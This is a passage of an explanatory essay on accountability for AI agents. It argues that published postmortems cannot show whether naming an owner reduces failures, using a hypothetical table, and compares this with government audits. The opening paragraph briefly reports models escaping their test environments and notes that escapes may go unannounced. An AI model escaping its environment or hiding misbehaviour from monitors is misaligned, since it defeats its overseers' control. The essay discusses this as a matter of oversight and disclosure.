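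A company can disclose only the problems it has noticed. OpenAI reported that new safeguards on a model it used internally had caught considerably more misbehaviour. It judged what they missed to be minor, but it could judge only the misses it later found. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* about models that escaped their test environments. They were mostly discovered because they announced that they had finished a task, and a model that escaped for another reason might not announce anything.

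Fried and Sabin describe what models did in the six incidents, but not which team had provided the access, who had accepted the risk or whether anybody had raised it before. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the causes included rapidly improving models and "things internally that we can change and improve". Without knowing what those things were, readers cannot tell whether clearer ownership would have helped.

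### The missing comparison

Even with more detail, published postmortems would share the weakness Perrow saw in accident inquiries, which look only at systems that failed. Without data on similar firms whose agents did not fail, postmortems could not show whether naming an owner makes a difference.

| | Firms with an owner for the whole agent | Firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 200 | 800 |
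| Serious failures in a year | 10 | 40 |
| Share of firms that fail | 5% | 5% |

Firms without a named owner for AI risks make up 80 per cent of all firms and account for 80 per cent of failures. Chance alone would produce that share of failures, so it is not evidence for naming an owner.

Not every failure is made public. Suppose a fifth of firms have an owner for AI risks, and having one makes a firm more likely to notice a failure and write about it. If the firms with owners publish five accounts in total and the others also publish five, half of the published failures come from a fifth of the firms, and ownership appears to do harm. The companies whose failures are best documented, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, mostly had to explain something that customers, journalists or another company had already noticed. A company can also fix a failure without publishing an account of it,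 as when a retailer quietly repays its losses and corrects its index.

Comparing the failure rates of agents with and without a clear owner would be fair only if the agents had similar powers, because firms may assign owners to their most dangerous agents first. An agent that can move $50,000 will cause more expensive failures than one that recommends shoes, whoever owns it.

Audits avoid part of this problem because they can begin without a failure. The Australian auditors could count the models without ethics assessments because they started from a list of all the models. They could also find that something had not happened, such as a meeting of the ethics panel, whereas a postmortem usually begins with an event. Auditors also publish recommendations, replies and target dates, so someone can later check whether the recommendations were followed.

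Audits do not show that unclear roles cause harm. The Australian auditors expected the tax office to define responsibilities and found that it had not fully done so, which is a failure by their standard whether or not any taxpayer was harmed. VA's inspectors identified risks to patients but did not trace any injury to a chat tool. The Australian National Audit Office began by examining how agencies govern AI tools and plans to develop the skills to test how the tools work in practice.

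A financial supervisor could compare how long errors continue at firms where one person can stop an AI system's payments and at firms where nobody can do so alone. It can require firms to say who owns each AI system and to report its failures, and it could limit the comparison to AI customer service agents that can pay out similar sums. None of the reviews in Australia, Britain or the United States has reported such a comparison.
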